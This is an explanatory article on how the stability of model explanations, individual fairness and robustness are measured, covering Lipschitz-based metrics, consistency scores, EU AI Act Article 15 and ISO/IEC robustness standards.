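Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that an explanation should stay roughly the same for nearly identical inputs. They measure its stability around an input x with a local Lipschitz constant,

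L̂(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within distance ε of x.

They searched for the worst x′ with an optimiser that ran each explanation method up to 200 times, or 40 times for the slower ones, so the result is a lower bound. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, they compared only pairs of real examples from the test set.

They tested two kinds of explanation method. Gradient methods use the slopes of the model's score with respect to the input features. Perturbation methods, such as LIME and SHAP, run the model on altered inputs and record how the output changes. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many random variations of the input. SHAP estimates how much each feature adds to the score, averaged over different combinations of the other features.

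Most methods were unstable, and perturbation methods were generally less stable than gradient methods. On handwritten digits, LIME was affected most, although the added noise barely changed the classifier's probabilities. Gradient methods could also be very unstable. In one photograph of a dog, a barely visible change moved the predicted class's probability from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different map of important pixels.

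The search had fewer runs in which to find a bad case for LIME and SHAP, so it probably favoured them. LIME's random sampling may have counted against it, because it can produce two different explanations of the same input, and dividing even a small random difference by a tiny distance gives a large ratio. The scale of LIME's attributions may also have counted against it, because L̂, like any Lipschitz constant, depends on the scale of the outputs.

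### Max-sensitivity and fidelity

The local Lipschitz constant can be infinite for gradient explanations of ReLU networks, because the gradient jumps when a neuron switches on. In the earlier two-neuron network, ReLU(3x₁) + 2 · ReLU(x₂), the gradient is (3, 2) at the input (0.01, 1) and (0, 2) at (−0.01, 1). The explanation changes by 3 over a distance of 0.02, so the ratio is 150, and it rises to 15,000 for points 0.0002 apart on opposite sides of x₁ = 0.

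Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, avoid this by leaving out the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a radius r:

SENS(x, r) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖, over all x′ within distance r of x.

Max-sensitivity at (0.01, 1) with a radius of 0.1 is 3. If the explanation has a local Lipschitz constant L̂ within radius r, max-sensitivity is at most L̂ · r, but it is finite for any explanation with bounded values. In practice, testers estimate max-sensitivity from random samples, which gives a lower bound.

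An explanation method that gives the same list of numbers for every input has a max-sensitivity of 0, but it explains nothing. Yeh and colleagues therefore also measure infidelity, the average squared error when the explanation is used to predict how the score will change:

INFD = average of (I · e(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²,

where I is a random change to the input. In the two-neuron network at (1, 1), subtracting 0.5 from the first input lowers the score by 1.5. The gradient (3, 2) predicts exactly that, so its error is 0. A constant explanation of (0, 0) predicts no change, so its squared error is 2.25.

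These are some of their results for both measures, where lower is better. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a line from a reference image to the input. SmoothGrad averages explanations over noisy copies of the input. They designed the explanation in the last row to minimize infidelity when square patches of the image are removed, and they also tested it by removing square patches.

| Explanation | MNIST: sensitivity | MNIST: infidelity | ImageNet: sensitivity | ImageNet: infidelity |
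|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.56 | 2.38 | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| Gradient with SmoothGrad | 0.28 | 1.89 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 1.88 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.26 | 1.72 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Optimised for square patches | 0.24 | 0.46 | 1.33 | 0.04 |

Smoothing made these explanations more stable without making them less faithful. Yeh and colleagues say it improved both measures for every method and dataset, but their results include ties. For example, the gradient's sensitivity on CIFAR-10 was 1.15 with and without smoothing. On ImageNet, the explanation with the lowest infidelity was also the least stable, so ranking explanations by stability alone would have put the most faithful one last.

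They also asked 16 people to use explanations to work out whether a classifier relied on a picture or its caption. Participants were right 47 to 53 percent of the time, about chance, with three standard kinds of explanation, including a smoothed one, and 88 percent of the time with an explanation optimised for infidelity. But the optimised explanation had an advantage, because its design used the same division between picture and caption that participants had to judge. Each figure comes from only 32 answers.

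Smoothing stabilizes explanations for the same reason that randomized smoothing stabilizes predictions. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives SmoothGrad and a continuous version of LIME a Lipschitz constant of G/(2σ), where G is the largest gradient length and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This constant is too small for some functions whose gradient changes sign. For |x| with σ = 1, the averaged gradient is 2Φ(x) − 1, whose slope at zero is about 0.80, but the formula gives 0.5. Rounding the corner of |x| slightly to give it a gradient everywhere barely changes that slope. Replacing 1/2 with √(2/π), or about 0.80, gives a valid bound. The bound applies to the exact average, which LIME in practice only estimates from a finite sample.

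A smoothed explanation describes the area around an input more than the input itself. At (−0.01, 1), the first neuron in the two-neuron network is off and the gradient for x₁ is 0, but SmoothGrad with σ = 0.5 gives about 1.5 because the neuron is on for nearly half of the noisy copies. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which calls infidelity and max-sensitivity standard metrics, likewise concludes that the real conflict is between fidelity at a single point and average fidelity over its neighbourhood, and that stability and fidelity are not strictly opposed.

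### When an explanation should change

If a small change to the input makes a model use different evidence, a faithful explanation should change too. A metric that penalizes every change would favour a less faithful explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise this problem themselves and say that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. A developer debugging a model may want to see every influence on the output, including background noise. Someone using the model to study what it predicts may want only the influences that stay the same between similar inputs.

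Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, respond by comparing the change in the explanation with the change in the model's behaviour. They define three versions of relative stability:

- Relative input stability: max ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / ‖(x − x′) / x‖
- Relative representation stability: max ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / ‖(z(x) − z(x′)) / z(x)‖
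- Relative output stability: max ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

Here z(x) is the list of values in a hidden layer, h(x) is the list of scores, and the divisions inside the norms are entry by entry. The maximum covers altered inputs near x that keep the same predicted label. If a denominator is almost zero, the formula uses a small fixed number instead. Despite the names, a higher value means a less stable explanation.

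If a 1 percent change in the input changes the explanation by 50 percent, relative input stability is 50, however much the model's hidden layer changes. If the hidden layer also changes by 50 percent, relative representation stability is 1, which suggests that the explanation changed because the hidden layer did. If the hidden layer changes by only 1 percent, relative representation stability is 50, which suggests a problem with the explanation.

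Agarwal and colleagues tested six explanation methods and a control that assigned importance at random. They used three datasets on people's credit risk, bail and income, with 100 test cases per dataset and 50 altered versions of each case. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable on average, by 12.7 percent, when they compared explanations with the model's hidden layer or scores.

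Relative stability allows an explanation to change when the model changes, but it doesn't penalize one that stays the same when it should change. A constant explanation therefore scores 0, the best possible result, on all three versions.

The formulas also have numerical problems. In the two-neuron network, moving from (0.01, 1) to (−0.01, 1) changes the explanation by 100 percent and the input by 200 percent, so the ratio is 0.5. In the other direction, the first entry of the starting explanation is 0, so the formula divides by zero. The output version uses the absolute change in the scores, so multiplying all scores by 10 makes an explanation look ten times more stable if its relative change stays the same.

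A stable explanation can be less accurate than an unstable one. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested LIME, SHAP and a third method on logistic regression and naive Bayes, two simple kinds of model whose workings can be used to check the explanations. SHAP had the best local Lipschitz values. LIME was the least stable overall but gave the most accurate explanations.

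*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) defines stability differently, for explanations that select a set of important features. The definition depends on whether the classifier's prediction changes when up to r more features are added to the set. An explanation has "hard" stability if no such addition changes the prediction. "Soft" stability measures how often the prediction stays the same, so it is a consistency metric.

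For example, if an explanation selects 3 of 10 features and r is 2, there are 29 sets to check, including the original. If the prediction is the same for 26 of them, the stability rate is about 90 percent. In one image example, LIME and SHAP selected largely overlapping areas but had very different stability rates, so two explanations that look alike to a person can differ in how well they support the prediction. The stability rate measures whether the selected features are enough for the prediction, but it does not show whether the explanation would change for a slightly different image.

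### Similar people and similar decisions

Individual fairness is the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues expressed it as a Lipschitz condition in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). A decision rule M gives each person x a probability for every possible outcome, and the condition is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for all people x and y,

where d(x, y) is a distance between 0 and 1 that states how different the two people are for the task at hand. D is the statistical distance between their outcome probabilities. If the only outcomes are approval and refusal, D is the difference between the two approval probabilities.

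Suppose two loan applicants are 0.1 apart. Approval probabilities of 70 and 62 percent satisfy the Lipschitz condition because they differ by less than 0.1, but 70 and 55 percent do not. A bank that approves only applicants above a fixed credit score breaks the condition unless any two people on opposite sides of the cut-off are at least 1 apart. The approval probability jumps from 0 to 1 at the cut-off, and the same kind of jump prevents a predicted label from having a Lipschitz constant. The bank can remove the jump by making the probability rise gradually with the score, but then chance decides whether some applicants near the cut-off get a loan.

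Dwork and colleagues show that the condition guarantees similar approval rates for two groups only if the groups are close in Earthmover distance, which is the smallest average distance between matched people when every member of one group is matched with someone in the other. Approval rates can differ by at most 5 percentage points if this distance is 0.05, but by as much as 40 points if it is 0.4. The researchers also give ways to force equal rates when the groups are far apart, while preserving as much individual fairness as possible.

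Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, tried to achieve both group and individual fairness by learning a new representation of the data. To measure individual fairness, they introduced a consistency score that compares each person's decision with those of the k most similar people in the dataset:

consistency = 1 − (1/N) · Σ |ŷᵢ − average decision for the k nearest neighbours of person i|,

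where N is the number of people and ŷᵢ is 1 for a positive decision and 0 for a negative one. If a person labelled 1 has five neighbours labelled 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, the neighbours' average is 0.6. That person contributes 1 − |1 − 0.6| = 0.6 to the average.

The Lipschitz condition applies to every pair of people, while the consistency score is an average, so it can hide serious unfairness towards a few. If ten people in 1,000 get the opposite decision from all five of their neighbours, and nobody else has them as a neighbour, the score can still be 0.99. The score also treats the five nearest people as similar even if they are far away. An applicant with an unusual career may have no truly similar neighbours, and a different decision for that person may be justified.

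### Who chooses the distance

Both measures depend on a judgement about which differences between people matter. Dwork and colleagues assume that a suitable distance already exists. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, this distance should ideally capture the truth, or else society's best approximation of it, and should be open to public discussion. In this scheme, society provides the distance and the company provides a measure of how useful each decision is. A program then finds the most useful decision rule that satisfies the condition.

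It is not clear how society would agree on such a distance. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) describes the Lipschitz definition as appealing but says it does not specify what makes two people similar. The paper mentions Ilvento's proposal to have a human arbiter help decide. This makes the judgement explicit, but shifts the disagreement to who the arbiter should be.

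With the consistency score, an analyst can choose a distance without noticing. The version in fairdo, a Python library, takes the data, the decisions and the number of neighbours, which is five by default. It has no separate setting for the distance, so the choice of columns and their units can determine who counts as similar. Consider three loan applicants:

| Applicant | Income | Years in current job |
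|---|---|---|
| A | £30,000 | 2 |
| B | £30,500 | 12 |
| C | £33,000 | 2 |

If income is measured in pounds, A's nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance is B, because the £500 difference between A and C counts far more than the ten-year difference between A and B. If income is measured in thousands of pounds, A's nearest neighbour is C. If the bank approves A and C but refuses B, switching from pounds to thousands raises A's contribution, calculated with one neighbour, from 0 to 1.

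A poor choice of distance can also hide discrimination. Suppose the distance between a resident of one district and a resident of another is always 1. A bank could approve everyone in the first district and refuse everyone in the second without breaking the Lipschitz condition. The consistency score would also be perfect if each person's nearest neighbours lived in the same district.

A constant classifier meets the fairness condition whatever distance is used. If a bank refuses everyone, any two people have the same outcome probabilities, so D is 0 and cannot exceed d. Every decision also matches the average of the neighbours' decisions, so the consistency score is 1. The company's measure of usefulness normally keeps the program from choosing such a rule, but the fairness condition does not. As with constant answers in accuracy tests, an evaluator has to check separately whether the decisions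 are good.

A perfectly accurate classifier can have a low consistency score. If three of five similar borrowers repay their loans and two do not, the correct predictions for them will differ. Calculating the score for the true outcomes as well would show how much inconsistency is already in the data, but not whether those outcomes were fair.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle" (European Commission, *Article 15*). High-risk systems include some used in employment, education and law enforcement, and some safety components of products.

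"Consistently" here appears to mean that performance should not deteriorate over time, which is different from giving similar inputs the same answer. The article also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. A flip rate could help assess whether a system meets this requirement, but the article does not mention one.

The article also requires a system to resist attempts by unauthorised people to exploit its weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against adversarial examples. Worst-case tests and certified radii fit this requirement better than an average flip rate, because an attacker can choose the input.

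Article 15 requires providers to state in the instructions for use the system's level of accuracy and the metrics they used to measure it, but it has no matching rule for robustness. It does not name a metric, a perturbation set or a minimum score, and leaves the technical details to future work by telling the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The law's introductory text is slightly broader. The passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* says providers should declare the expected level of "performance metrics" and links the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the state of the art.

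### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 requires

The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to assess the robustness of neural networks with formal methods, which use mathematical proof. It defines stability as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change, and sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies. According to a note in the standard, a more sensitive network is less likely to change its output when the input change is informative. "Less likely" is probably a mistake for "more likely", since the standard defines sensitivity as variation in the output.

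For a classifier, a stability criterion tests whether a decision holds for every input in a stated domain. For example, it can test whether a car photograph still gets the label "car" when rotated by any angle up to 5 degrees. A criterion can also be open-ended, such as how large a domain is stable. A certified radius answers this only partly, because it is a lower bound on that size.

A sensitivity criterion limits how much a network's output may vary over a domain, and the standard recommends it especially for networks that predict numbers. A Lipschitz bound can prove that a network meets the criterion.

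A test on a finite list of altered images usually cannot prove either criterion, because the domain contains many more images, but a single flip is a counterexample that can disprove one. The standard also allows an inconclusive result, which suits images that withstand an attack but have no certificate.

The standard requires evaluators to define the domain and what they want to prove, and to set thresholds for sensitivity. Comparisons between networks must use the same task, domain and objective. But its definitions and criteria for stability and sensitivity do not prescribe a Lipschitz constant, a flip rate or a pass mark. It lists several possible proof methods, including Fast-Lip, which uses bounds on the local Lipschitz constant. Under the standard, a stability criterion also needs existing information about the expected output, which helps to rule out constant classifiers.

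ISO/IEC 24029-2 has a separate criterion called relevance, which concerns how inputs rank by their effect on the output. An evaluator could use it to check, for example, whether a network recognizes a vehicle by its wheels. The standard warns that experts may disagree about the results and suggests settling disputes by a vote. It does not cover whether the ranking stays the same for similar inputs, which the explanation metrics measure.

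The draft standard ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 defines stability as an AI system's ability to produce the same output under specified perturbations. This definition is closer to a consistency metric because it makes the choice of perturbations explicit.

### The European harmonised standards

Following a European harmonised standard can create a legal presumption that a system complies with the AI Act. International standards are voluntary, and following one does not by itself create that presumption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, publish the harmonised standards, and the Commission then checks them against the law. If it approves a standard, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal, and systems that follow the standard are presumed to conform.

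The standards have taken longer than planned. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026, and asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly to allow time for the standards. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components in regulated products.

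On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that the Official Journal had published a reference to EN 18286:2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. This quality management standard covers how a company organizes its work on high-risk AI, so it is unlikely to specify which robustness metric a provider should use or what score is good enough.

The people who write the more technical standards may have to make choices such as which perturbations count and which errors are acceptable, so the public has an interest in how they work. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).
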